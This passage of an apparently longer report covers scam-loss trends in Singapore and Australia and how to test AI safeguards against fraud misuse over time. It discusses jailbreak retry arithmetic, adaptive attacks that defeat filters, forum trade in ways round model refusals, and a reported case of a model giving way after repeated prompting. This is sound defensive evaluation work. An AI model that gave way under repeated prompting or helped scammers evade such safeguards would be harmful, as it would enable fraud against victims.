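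The police also revise their figures upwards as more information comes in. They first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million (Must Share News, *Scam cases in S'pore drop by 26% in first half of 2025*, 2025) and later raised the figure to S$500.2 million. The 17.9% fall in 2026 is calculated from the revised 2025 figure and an unrevised 2026 figure. Using the first published figure for each year, the fall is 10%.

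The next table shows how scammers first contacted their victims, with the last category calculated from the police totals.

| First contact | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 3,206 | 1,631 | −1,575 |
| Social media | 5,883 | 4,488 | −1,395 |
| Messaging platforms | 4,731 | 4,636 | −95 |
| Online shopping platforms | 1,857 | 1,890 | +33 |
| All others | 3,967 | 4,176 | +209 |

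If scammers had moved from phone calls to another channel, that channel should have grown by hundreds of cases. The increases total 242 cases, against falls of more than 3,000. Displacement to other channels within Singapore was therefore probably small. The figures cannot show whether callers turned to victims in other countries.

Several controls could explain the fall in phone scams. Police disrupted 47,500 mobile lines in those six months, and from February nobody could hold more than ten SIM cards on contract. The major banks were also adding app notifications that tell customers whether a call is really from the bank. The brief doesn't separate the effects of these measures. On 6 June, banks dropped the payment nicknames that scammers had used as a disguise, and passkeys for the national login system began on 1 July 2026. Both changes came too late to have much effect on the figures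 for January to June.

Fraud showed some signs of displacement by method and victim in 2025. Cases in which scammers posed as government officials rose by 123.6% while scams as a whole fell, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). DollarsAndSense reports that people aged 65 and over went from 8.4% of victims to 14.8%. If each case had one victim, the number of older victims rose from about 4,300 to 5,500, so their higher share did not come only from a fall among younger people. Measurements that ended in December 2025 would have missed the reversal of both trends in the first half of 2026, when impersonation of officials fell by 23% and older people's share of victims went down slightly.

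Scammers also changed how they collected money. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports at least 131 cases in 2025 that involved gold bars, which are harder for the authorities to trace. Police saw handovers of cash, gold and luxury watches continue in 2026. The use of gold looks like an adaptation to faster freezing of accounts, since banks cannot freeze gold bars. It also takes more work, because somebody has to collect the gold in person.

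Scammers can also get round a national control by changing how they send messages. Singapore's government sends its texts under the protected name gov.sg, but scammers posing as couriers now use iMessage, with foreign numbers or random email addresses as the sender. Protecting a sender's name on ordinary texts doesn't stop scammers who don't pretend to be that sender.

### Australia

Reported losses in Australia fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to about A$2.0 billion in 2024, then rose to A$2.18 billion in 2025. The National Anti-Scam Centre, which the government opened in July 2023, puts the 2025 figure 29.7% below the 2022 peak. Comparing with the worst year makes any defence look more effective, since losses in 2021 were only A$1.8 billion. Still, losses have stayed well below the peak for two years, and early figures for 2026 are encouraging. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands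 of scam websites taken down* (2026) records a 17% fall in the first quarter in losses reported to Scamwatch, the centre's public reporting service.

Some of the increase in reported losses in 2025 came from changes in reporting. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) combines five sources. Losses reported to one of them, the financial regulator ASIC, rose by A$41.6 million after ASIC introduced a simpler online form and a group of overseas victims complained about the same scheme. That is about a quarter of the national increase, before allowing for people who reported to more than one body. The centre also corrected its previous report, which had left out about 27,000 bank reports with losses because a spreadsheet ran out of rows.

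A fall in scam reports does not necessarily mean that fewer people are losing money. Reports of scam texts to Australia's Scamwatch fell by 62%, from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, but the money lost to these scams rose. People may well have received fewer scam texts, since phone companies blocked more than 153 million of them in 2025. But most people who report to Scamwatch have lost nothing, and the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to make them. The centre suggests that some may have grown tired of reporting or gone to other organisations. Across all types of scam, reports to Scamwatch fell by about 49,000, while reports from people who had lost money rose by about 5,800.

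The fall in phone scams looks more like a real success, because reports, reports with losses and the amount lost all fell in 2025, with the amount lost down 32.4%. Losses to scams that began online rose by 21.8%, to A$158.5 million. This is consistent with fraud moving from calls to websites and social media, but online scams also grew in Britain, and the Australian rise may have the same causes.

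The centre's estimate of what its website takedowns achieved assumes that the effect lasts, which is also the flaw in multiplying one good week by 52. The centre had about 7,500 scam addresses removed in 2025 and puts the losses avoided at A$89.4 million, or roughly A$12,000 per address, based on the average loss reported for each. The estimate is reasonable only if each removed site would have gone on to take that much and the scammer did not replace it. Phishing kits can produce thousands of addresses a day, so scammers probably replaced many of the sites within hours. To correct the estimate, the centre would need to record how soon each scam reappeared at a new address.

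Australia's register of text-message senders should be easier to evaluate. Phone companies are to mark, and eventually block, texts that use an unregistered brand name. The register was due to become mandatory on 1 July 2026, and only 71 names were in the pilot at the end of 2025, so it can't explain that year's fall in reports of text scams. A fair test would compare losses from text scams in the second half of 2026 with the same months of 2025, and count iMessage scams separately to see whether scammers had moved there.

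## Deciding what a one-off safeguard test can show

Measuring the half-life of a defence takes months of data, but someone has to decide whether to launch it before those data exist. Often the only evidence then is a static evaluation. Suppose an AI developer sends its model 500 scam requests and the model refuses 490. The 98% refusal rate applies only to those 500 requests, and fraud operations will write their own and reword any that don't work.

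Many security researchers argue that static evaluations overstate protection. The argument has four premises:

1. Attackers can see whether an attempt worked.
2. They can try again cheaply.
3. Once somebody finds a workaround, others reuse it and share it.
4. The test cases stay the same while the attackers change.

If all of this is true, the measured block rate is an upper bound on real protection, and real protection falls further below it over time. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, describe a growing imbalance in which attackers keep learning about a defence that does not adapt to them. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, studied attacks that hijack AI agents and concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive. Most of this work is about computer security, so each premise is worth checking against what fraud operations do.

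### How well the premises fit fraud

Attackers usually see the result of a request to an AI model, because a refusal appears within seconds. In a Chinese surveillance case that Anthropic describes, Claude correctly refused a request but gave way on further prompting. Some defences reveal less, as when Facebook let suspected phishers go on seeing messages that never reached anyone. For much of fraud, though, this feedback hardly matters, because a scammer who asks for a translation of "good morning" gets it at the first attempt.

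Trying again costs little, but it isn't free. The fake dating and social media profiles that scam companies used often came with IDs costing $70 to $100, according to Gressel and colleagues. That is a lot to risk on one message, but little compared with the tens of thousands of dollars a victim may lose. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, people trade chatbot accounts and ask for help evading bans. Since January 2026 they have also talked much more about racks of phones and borrowed home internet connections, which get round technology companies' per-device limits. A group that already has such equipment can make another attempt for very little money.

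Fraud operations share some workarounds, since one update to a phishing kit reaches every customer. Ways around AI refusals seem to spread less well. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had grown frustrated since late 2024, because working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to sharing older methods for open-weight models. These methods keep working because a downloaded model doesn't change, but the models are slower and generally much less capable.

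Open forums may make attackers' prospects look worse than they are. Criminals who sell scripts sometimes give them away once the scripts stop working well, and anyone with a reliable way past a leading model's refusals has good reason to keep quiet about it.

The safeguard can also change, even when the test cases stay fixed. If workarounds last only a week, developers are presumably fixing the weaknesses, so a safeguard that blocks 90% of attempts in May could block 95% in June.

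The conclusion therefore holds only under two conditions. First, the test cases must be no harder than real attempts for the block rate to be an upper bound on protection. A test of elaborate laboratory attacks may well understate protection against scammers who give up after one refusal. Second, attackers must find workarounds faster than the developer closes them for protection to fall over time.

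### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Repetition can turn a small failure rate into a large one. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

*chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With a 2% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 35 attempts | 100 attempts |
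|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 16% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 83% | 99% |

Even if a model refuses all 500 test requests, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 45% chance of at least one success.

But real attempts are not independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI safety testing, points out that near-identical retries, independently varied attempts and adaptive attacks produce different curves.

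The formula overstates an attacker's chance of success because similar attempts tend to fail together. Suppose the 2% average arises because two requests in every hundred always work and the other 98 never do. Somebody who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times then has a 2% chance of success, not the 87% the formula gives. Real attempts usually fall somewhere between these extremes. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, raised the average success rate of its attacks from 57% to 80% by repeating them, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If the attempts had been independent, two would have been enough to reach 82%.

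Other experiments fall between the extremes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an informal count in which only about 42% of 50 harmful goals produced at least one success in 100 attempts. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), three runs of the same 60 attacks on an AI agent gave similar totals, but the number of successes changed at least once in 14 of 30 categories. Repeating a failed attack is sometimes worthwhile, but much less so than the formula implies.

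Learning, by contrast, makes an attacker more likely to succeed than an early test would predict. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time in the first 50 attempts and, after learning from them, 5% of the time in the next 50. The chance of at least one success across all 100 attempts is about 95%. A tester who measured only the initial 1% rate would predict 63%.

Bans limit the number of attempts. If the developer bans an account after 20 attempts, a 2% chance per attempt gives that account a 33% chance of success. A scammer who keeps buying replacements will need three accounts on average, or $30 if each costs $10. The formula is therefore likely to overstate the danger from a worker who pastes in the same request repeatedly, but more likely to understate the danger from a supplier who tries many variations and sells the one that works.

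The right measure also depends on how many successes the attacker needs. Someone who wants a convincing fake arrest warrant may need only one, because they can copy it for every victim. A romance scammer who needs 1,000 messages a day gains almost nothing from a model that answers 2% of the time, and has to find a method that works nearly every time. For bulk conversation, the success rate per attempt is a better guide than the chance of succeeding at least once.

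### Static and adaptive results in the laboratory

Laboratory studies show that a defence can block almost all existing attacks and still fail against attacks designed to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority of the 12 had originally reported near-zero attack success. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026), a defence that remembers past queries cut the success rates of two leading attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. After the researchers redesigned the attacks, success rates reached up to 100%.

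Le and colleagues tried fixed and adaptive attacks on the same model with requests from the same benchmark, which makes their comparison unusually direct. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with no added defence, with the filter Llama Guard 3, and with the team's own defence, which generates new rules for itself after each failure.

| Type of attack | No added defence | Llama Guard 3 | Defence that updates itself |
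|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 26% | 3% | 1% |
| Ready-made attacks | 26% | 8% | 3% |
| One adaptive attack | 50% | 40% | 8% |
| Another adaptive attack | 98% | 98% | 18% |

The last row suggests that Llama Guard 3 made no difference, though a buyer who saw only the first two rows would think it was a good filter.

The gap can be smaller. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that the highest success rate against each defence rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points when the attacks became adaptive. Even that may overestimate the gap, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40, chosen from the vulnerable cases.

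Even a safeguard's result against an adaptive attack may not hold for later attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that the same filter let through 3% of harmful requests under one adaptive attack and 19% under another.

These experiments mostly used requests for help with things like weapons and cybercrime, or tried to hijack AI agents, and none was about scams. They are strong evidence that a safeguard can have a serious weakness despite a near-zero result on a static test, but weak evidence about how often scammers would find it.

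### The case for static tests

An expert test with vast resources will often make a safeguard look worse than it is against an ordinary scammer, because most fraudsters have neither the skill nor the patience of a research team. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Sabolić and colleagues allowed one of their attacks up to 250,000 queries per harmful request. On the forums, by contrast, low-skilled users preferred ready-made scripts, and Hughes and colleagues found no community working together on prompts for malware. A scammer who is refused may try another model instead, and many forum members thought DeepSeek had lighter restrictions than American models.

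This objection is much weaker against organised fraud. One competent supplier can serve hundreds of unskilled customers, and Hughes and colleagues did not study closed groups or organised crime. Attackers don't always need a large budget. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the more successful attack used a thirtieth of the other's budget. Many people trying at once can also find what a small team misses. In a public competition that CAISI helped analyse, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. Also, if scammers respond to refusals by moving to a weaker model, the first developer's block rate will stay high while the fraud continues.

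A safeguard can be worth having even if it only makes misuse harder and more expensive. Hughes and colleagues concluded that refusals and similar measures add enough difficulty and cost to hold back large-scale criminal use, though they don't stop motivated attackers. In a case outside fraud, a bird flu researcher in an unsupported country got round Anthropic's regional block, but the company's classifiers confined the researcher to its weakest models, which provided mainly clerical help.

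Whether extra cost is enough to stop a scam depends on how widely the scammers can spread it:

*added cost per target = cost of finding a workaround ÷ number of targets reached before it stops working*

Suppose a workaround costs $2,000 to find and lasts a week. An operation that reaches 1,000 people in that time pays $2 per person. That would make a scheme that earns $1 per person unprofitable, but would barely reduce the profit of one that takes $50,000 from a single victim. If 50 operations of the same size share the workaround, the cost drops to four cents per person. A static test doesn't measure how much a workaround costs or how long it lasts, so it can't show whether an imperfect safeguard is good enough.

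Fixed tests are better than adaptive ones for comparing versions of a model. If the old version refused 490 of the 500 scam requests and the new one refuses 450, something has probably gone wrong, and the developer can look at the 40 or more requests that the new version handled differently. The stable totals in *SkillSafetyBench* suggest that chance alone seldom produces large differences.

Bad results are also more informative than good ones. A safeguard that fails on plain, well-known scam requests will fail against real scammers, and testers don't need an expensive adaptive test to show this. A good result is weaker evidence, especially if the developer has trained the model on the same cases, because the model may have learned to recognise those 500 requests without getting any better at recognising scams in general.

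Some defences last. Fraud with copied bank cards has been declining in Britain since 2008, thanks to chips. An AI defence that He and colleagues trained on a wide variety of attacks kept the success rate of all six adaptive attacks they tried below 10%. The self-updating defence in the table above also did fairly well. But both teams were testing their own defences, as were many of the people whose defences Nasr and colleagues later broke. It would be sensible to wait until outsiders have attacked the new defences before concluding that they last.

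He and colleagues also offer an explanation for the difference. The defences that failed looked for text that resembled known attacks, so an attacker could get past them by rewording. Their defence checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which an attacker who plants instructions in a web page cannot change. A defence that depends on wording may get the same score in a static test as one that depends on something harder to change, so it helps to ask what an attacker would have to change to get past each.

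### Testing the wrong thing

Even an adaptive test can mislead if it covers only single messages. Suppose expert testers spend a week trying to make a model write openly fraudulent messages, and succeed in 1% of their attempts. An operation that uses the model only to translate affectionate messages, and has its own staff write the lies about money, will still get nearly everything it asks for. The 1% figure may be accurate, but it has almost no bearing on that scam. Messages in a romance scam can look harmless one at a time, which is why three filters detected 0.0% of romance scams and why GTG-15001's fake dating profiles could exchange millions of messages.

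The fraud is easier to see across a whole operation. Schneier (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams*, quotes an account of a scam network whose stories varied, but the same pattern of fake profiles and forged documents appeared across its users. A tester who looked at only one translated message would have missed that pattern.

Developers can't solve the problem just by checking every message and acting on any alarm. The simulated romance scams in Gressel and colleagues' filter test had 30 to 50 turns a day for seven days, or about 280 in all. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, it will flag about 24% of honest conversations of that length at least once. A false alarm rate that looks tiny in a test of single messages therefore becomes too high in long conversations.

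Gressel and colleagues suggest judging the course of a conversation instead, for example by looking for intimacy that grows unusually fast and is followed by talk of money. This fits romance scams much better. But senior staff take over when it is time to ask for money, and if they don't use the same AI model, its developer will see only the growing intimacy.

Testers can make a similar mistake when they test layers of defence separately and multiply the miss rates. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their failures are independent. If both miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards and compared the results with estimates based on testing each one alone. Wherever the data were good enough to tell, more attacks got through than estimated. The combination also refused 83% of harmless requests in one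 test set, compared with a predicted 60%.

A static test can support the claims on the left of this table, but not, on its own, the ones on the right.

| Supported by a static test | Not supported by a static test alone |
|---|---|
| The model refused 490 of these 500 scam requests. | The model will stop 98% of attempts by fraud operations. |
| The new version refuses more of these requests than the old one. | Scammers will find the new version harder to get round. |
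| A known workaround no longer works in the form tested. | Variations on that workaround will fail too. |
| The safeguard fails on plain scam requests and needs more work. | A safeguard that passes is ready for organised attackers. |
| The filter flagged few harmless single messages. | The filter will rarely interrupt long, honest conversations. |
| Each layer blocked a certain share of these cases. | The layers together will block the share that multiplication predicts. |
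| The safeguard worked on these cases on the day of the test. | The safeguard has a long half-life. |
| The filter recognised these examples of scam messages. | The filter will reduce the number of victims or the money they lose. |

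## Testing and updating a safeguard over time

A static test cannot show how long a safeguard will last. A developer can learn more by testing against people who change their methods and by repeating the tests after release, and can then update the safeguard before it loses most of its effect. For these tests, the testers state the harm, choose the attackers, limit the attackers' resources, run several rounds, hold back some cases, record costs as well as successes, and decide in advance which results will lead to action.

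### The harm and the attackers

The testers first need a requirement that the safeguard could fail to meet. One way to write it, from the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, is to turn a rule for users into a duty for the developer. For example, "Users may not run romance scams" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from running romance scams", and the developer specifies which users it means.

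Testers also have to choose whether to count messages, accounts or whole operations. Messages are easy to test by the thousand and suit requests that are harmful on their own, such as one for a forged arrest warrant. Accounts suit harm that shows only in a pattern, such as one user courting 300 people. Testing a whole operation, with its own staff and perhaps a second AI provider, is closest to real fraud, but it is slow and covers so few cases that two runs of the same test may give very different results. If the unit is too small, however, the safeguard will score well while other companies keep reporting scams that use the model.

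The field evidence suggests three kinds of attacker. A lone buyer rents a tool and cannot repair it. A team in a scam compound has many workers and shared prompts, but perhaps no programmer. A supplier has programmers and loses customers if its product stops working.

Expert testers could play all three without restriction, which would find the most weaknesses but wouldn't show much about how well the safeguard stops ordinary scammers. Limiting each tester to what the real attacker could do gives a better estimate of everyday protection, but it requires guessing what those attackers can do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) calls for testers who are more competent on average than the attackers they stand in for, which it defines as novices with less than $30,000. This works for the lone buyer but may not work for the supplier, who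 could know more about evading account checks than anyone the developer can hire. If real unskilled users get past the safeguard but the test's lone buyer doesn't, the testers have probably left out the trade in tools.

Each attacker then gets a budget, a number of accounts and a fixed amount of feedback. The testers should see only what a real attacker would see, such as a refusal or a disabled account. Telling them which classifier stopped them will make the safeguard look weaker than it is. Giving them too few accounts will make it look stronger, but this mistake is easy to spot because successes stop when the testers lose their last account, while they still have ideas to try.

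Bans are awkward to test because a team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest telling testers when they would have lost an account and adding a time penalty to their score. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account. This saves a lot of effort, but it assumes that bans and refusals don't affect each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that tests of single layers were poor predictors of how the combined system performed. Time penalties are good enough for the early rounds, but at least one later run should use the whole system with real bans.

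Testers also need a reason to keep trying. Clymer and colleagues propose paying them a bonus for getting past the safeguard, hiring nobody who owns shares in the developer, and dropping people who do much worse than the rest. A bored team finds a few weaknesses in the first days and then no more, even if it keeps logging full hours.

### Rounds, held-back cases and records

Between rounds of testing, the attackers change their methods and the defender changes the safeguard. If both do so at once, the test is faster and more realistic, but nobody can tell whose change affected the result. If they take turns, any change in the result is likely due to either the side that made the latest change or chance. A test that ends right after the defender's update, before the attackers can respond, will make the safeguard look more effective than it is.

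The defender may use only information that would appear in real logs. It can learn automatically, as the defence built by Le and colleagues did. That defence started each set of tests with no rules, so the results measured how well it learned. But attackers can deliberately mislead a system that learns this way, and the testers should let them try. For example, a scammer might cause the safeguard to block so many honest couples that the developer has to loosen it.

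One round is worth running twice with no changes on either side, because testers can otherwise easily mistake variation between runs for adaptation. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the same attack on the same unprotected model, the two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.62.

Testers should hide some cases from the defender until the end. Holding back a random fifth is simple, but the visible cases will then include near-copies of the hidden ones. Holding back a whole language or type of story is a harder and more useful test. If the block rate rises from round to round on the visible cases but not on the hidden ones, the defender has learned to recognise the visible cases.

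The same goes for harmless conversations. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several detectors to flag 1% of one collection of harmless requests, but the rate changed on other collections. A romance-scam detector tuned on office emails could wrongly flag many conversations involving couples, language learners and users of honest companion apps.

Recording only successes and failures is easy, but it can hide a large difference between safeguards. Clymer and colleagues instead plot, for each tester, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent. Suppose two testers each get 20 requests through in 40 hours, one at a steady rate of one every two hours and the other all at once after 38 hours of failure. Their totals are the same, but the second tester has found a general workaround that a scammer could reuse in minutes. For fraud, the record should also include money spent on accounts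 and tools. A tester who fails for 40 hours is recorded as "more than 40 hours", so that the average includes the cases in which the safeguard did best.

The decision rule comes last in this list, but the testers should write it before the first round. A threshold fixed in advance may turn out to be wrong. A judgement made after testing can account for surprises, but the people making it have a product to launch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in relation to European rules for AI developers that criteria set beforehand stop a company from adjusting its tolerance for risk just before a release. A sensible compromise is a fixed threshold that managers can override only with a written reason. If they override it often, the threshold is either too strict or not being enforced.

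The rule also needs a limit on harm to honest users, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect block rate. Le and colleagues' definition of a good defence includes such a limit on how much the defence may reduce useful work.

### A worked test

Suppose a developer wants to prevent the automation of romance scams. Its new safeguard checks all of an account's activity and stops conversations that seem to be part of an effort to court several people at once. The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker's conversation succeeds if the AI persona keeps a simulated target talking for seven days, the point at which a real scammer would bring up money. Each attacker attempts 400 conversations per round, using its whole budget.

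| Attacker | Budget per round | Accounts | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone buyer | $200 | 5 | Nothing, until the supplier sends an update |
| Compound team | $400 | 20 | Prompts, pace and the way it shares out work |
| Supplier | $4,000 | 200 | All of that, and the software |

The developer sets two rules in advance. The first is that the developer must act if any attacker's cost per successful conversation falls below $1.40, because automation is then cheaper than forced labour. This threshold is based on a worker in a scam compound who costs $600 a month and keeps 100 conversations going, which is about $1.40 per conversation per week. The second rule is that the safeguard may wrongly block no more than 10 in every 10,000 ordinary users. The testers check this on 100,000 past accounts that reviewers judged honest.

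Each attacker's column gives the share of conversations blocked, then the cost per successful conversation.

| Round | What changed | Lone buyer | Compound team | Supplier | Ordinary users wrongly blocked, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguard launched | 96%, $12.50 | 80%, $5.00 | 60%, $25.00 | 4 |
| 2 | Attackers adapted | 95%, $10.00 | 25%, $1.33 | 10%, $11.11 | 4 |
| 3 | Defender updated | 97%, $16.67 | 70%, $3.33 | 55%, $22.22 | 8 |
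| 4 | Attackers adapted, and the lone buyer got the supplier's new version | 30%, $0.71 | 50%, $2.00 | 15%, $11.76 | 8 |
| 5 | Defender updated | 50%, $1.00 | 65%, $2.86 | 40%, $16.67 | 31 |

A developer who stopped after round 1 would report an average block rate of 79%. In round 2, the compound team gets three out of four conversations past the safeguard, at $1.33 each, and the first rule requires action.

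The update in round 3 has some lasting benefit. When the compound team adapts again in round 4, the safeguard still blocks half of its conversations, and AI costs the team more than its workers do. The block rate for the supplier drops back to 15%, but that rate doesn't measure how hard the workaround was to find. If the supplier needed 9 hours of work to find one in round 2 and 60 hours in round 4, the update made its job much harder.

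The lone buyer's results are the most misleading in the table. For three rounds the safeguard blocks at least 95% of this attacker's conversations, and a tester might well drop the profile as harmless. Once the supplier releases a new version, the lone buyer's successful conversations cost less than any other attacker's. The supplier's own figure of $11.76 is high only because it includes the cost of development, which 200 customers could cover by paying $20 each. A more realistic test would have let the compound team buy the tool too, as it probably would have done, since $0.71 is about half the cost of a human worker.

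The round 5 update breaks both rules. All three block rates go up, but the lone buyer still pays only $1.00, and the safeguard now wrongly blocks 31 ordinary users in 10,000. On a service with 10 million users, that means 31,000 people are wrongly blocked, up from 8,000 before the update. The developer raised the block rates largely by treating more honest users as scammers. Those rates are also probably as high as they will ever be, because the attackers haven't yet responded to the update. The developer should reject it and try something that depends less on the conversations, such as an identity check for accounts that run hundreds of chats at once.

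Small differences in the table mean little. With 400 conversations, two block rates can differ by up to about 7 percentage points by chance alone, and by more if many of the conversations come from the same account. The lone buyer's rates of 96%, 95% and 97% are therefore effectively the same.

### How often to update

If a safeguard loses half its effect every *h* weeks, the share left *t* weeks after an update is 2^(−t/h). Averaging this over the *R* weeks until the next update gives:

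*average share of the effect kept = (1 ÷ R) × ∫₀ᴿ 2^(−t/h) dt = h ÷ (R ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−R/h))*

If a safeguard's effectiveness has a half-life of eight weeks and an update every four weeks fully restores it, its average effectiveness is 8 ÷ (4 × 0.693) × (1 − 0.707), or about 85% of its starting level.

| Time between updates | Half-life of 2 weeks | Half-life of 8 weeks | Half-life of 20 weeks |
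|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| 4 weeks | 54% | 85% | 93% |
| 8 weeks | 34% | 72% | 87% |
| 26 weeks | 11% | 40% | 66% |

The share of its effect that a safeguard keeps depends only on the ratio of the time between updates to the half-life of the effect. Updating once per half-life keeps 72% of the effect, and updating twice keeps 85%, whether the half-life is two weeks or twenty.

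Updating a safeguard more often brings diminishing returns. The payment check that prevented 700 cases a week when new had a half-life of eight weeks. Updating it every four weeks instead of every eight prevents about 690 more cases per extra update, but going from every four weeks to every two prevents only about 200 more per extra update. Each update also takes engineers' time and may introduce new false alarms, so at some point it is better to look for a defence with a longer half-life.

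The formula assumes that each update restores the full effect. If each update closes only half the gap between the current effect and full effect, the average on a four-week schedule settles at about 65% instead of 85%. The decline is worse if each update reaches only 90% of the level the previous one reached. After 13 such updates, or one year, the safeguard would start the next period with 25% of its original effect, and its average over the year would be about 48%.

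Testing both right after each update and just before the next shows whether updates restore the safeguard's full effect. In the worked test, the block rate against the compound team was 80% at launch, 70% after the first update and 65% after the second. Neither update restored the full effect, so a developer who used 85% in a forecast would be too optimistic.

The formula also assumes that a safeguard's effectiveness declines smoothly, which is often wrong when scammers rent their tools. The average is the same if the safeguard works fully until some random moment and then not at all, provided half of all updates fail within *h* weeks. But any particular month may then be a complete success or an almost complete failure. A fixed update schedule is not enough in this case, because the developer also needs a way to notice the failure and issue a patch at once. The hypothetical developer in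 Clymer and colleagues' paper retrains its models every 24 hours on the workarounds it has found.

### Official guidance and safety cases

The AI Security Institute's principles outline most of this procedure. A developer states its requirements, describes its safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The description should include "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards working over time. Evidence can include both static tests and attacks by expert testers, and the institute wants outsiders to gather or check some of the evidence. Its summary recommends regular reassessment but sets no interval, so a developer still has to measure or guess a half-life.

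A safety case puts the evidence into a single argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to help an attacker, or that its safeguards stop the attacker from using its capabilities. A developer cannot make the first argument about romance scams, because scammers already use ordinary models for them.

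Clymer and colleagues work through the second kind. They want to connect the hours that testers need to a decision about release, which the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents as the paper's key contribution. In simplified form:

*extra harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × (chance of success with the safeguarded model − chance without any model)*

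The model uses the test results to estimate an attacker's chance of success. If a safeguard adds three weeks to the time it takes to get answers, some attackers will give up before they get them. Experts have to estimate how long attackers are willing to try, and Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

The paper also simulates what would happen if somebody published a workaround that defeated every safeguard at once. In the example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that promises to fix problems within one month has time to spare. The paper acknowledges that the one-month figure is arbitrary.

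This reasoning suits a threat in which a lone novice works for weeks towards one catastrophe, but it fits fraud poorly. The model uses a fixed number of attempts each year, but cheaper automation would attract more scammers. It treats attempts as independent, which is wrong when hundreds of customers rent one tool. It also treats answers beyond a daily quota as useless to the attacker, but a romance scammer can use every extra message to court another victim. A one-month deadline is also too long against an operation as fast as the dating-app studio GTG-15001. A developer could keep the structure of the argument, but should let the number of attempts rise as the cost per successful conversation falls, and set a much shorter deadline.

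The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models sets out the most detailed duties after release. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, developers commit to monitor their models after release and run lighter tests at trigger points chosen beforehand. They update their report on a model when something undermines its argument that the risk is acceptable, and for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They review their safety framework at least once a year. The tests have to match the skills of the relevant attackers and take into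 account "the probability that the effectiveness of their mitigations will change in the future", which comes close to requiring an estimate of how quickly a safeguard will lose its effectiveness.

Six months would be far too long to wait between updates to a fraud safeguard. If the safeguard's effect halves every eight weeks, updating it every six months would keep only 40% of the effect on average. The code doesn't tell developers to wait that long, since it also requires continuous monitoring, but a developer who treated the six-monthly report as the update schedule would be poorly protected for much of the year.

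Fraud is also mostly outside the code's scope. Developers must always assess four risks: weapons such as chemical and biological ones, loss of control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes a model deceiving "large populations", especially in long conversations with people who don't know what is influencing them. That arguably covers an automated romance scam with thousands of personas, but probably not a scam compound that uses AI to translate. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to economic security, but these count only if they are specific to the most advanced models, and romance scams work well with older ones.

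American guidance has a similar gap. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, concentrates on risks to public safety. CDT (2025), a digital rights group, argues in its comments on the draft that much of the advice, including monitoring for harm after release, is useful for other risks too. This advice is useful against fraud, but following it is voluntary.

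Developers' frameworks are mostly about catastrophes as well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies' plans for severe risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* allows the release of a model that would contribute substantially to one of its threat scenarios only if safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". A safeguard that meets that standard at release can fail a month later, so validation has to continue.

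The frameworks are weak even on their own subject. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the best earned only about a third of the available marks. These scores measure companies' written promises, and a company may do more in practice. But outsiders can seldom learn how a developer maintains its fraud safeguards from its framework.

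### Monitoring after release

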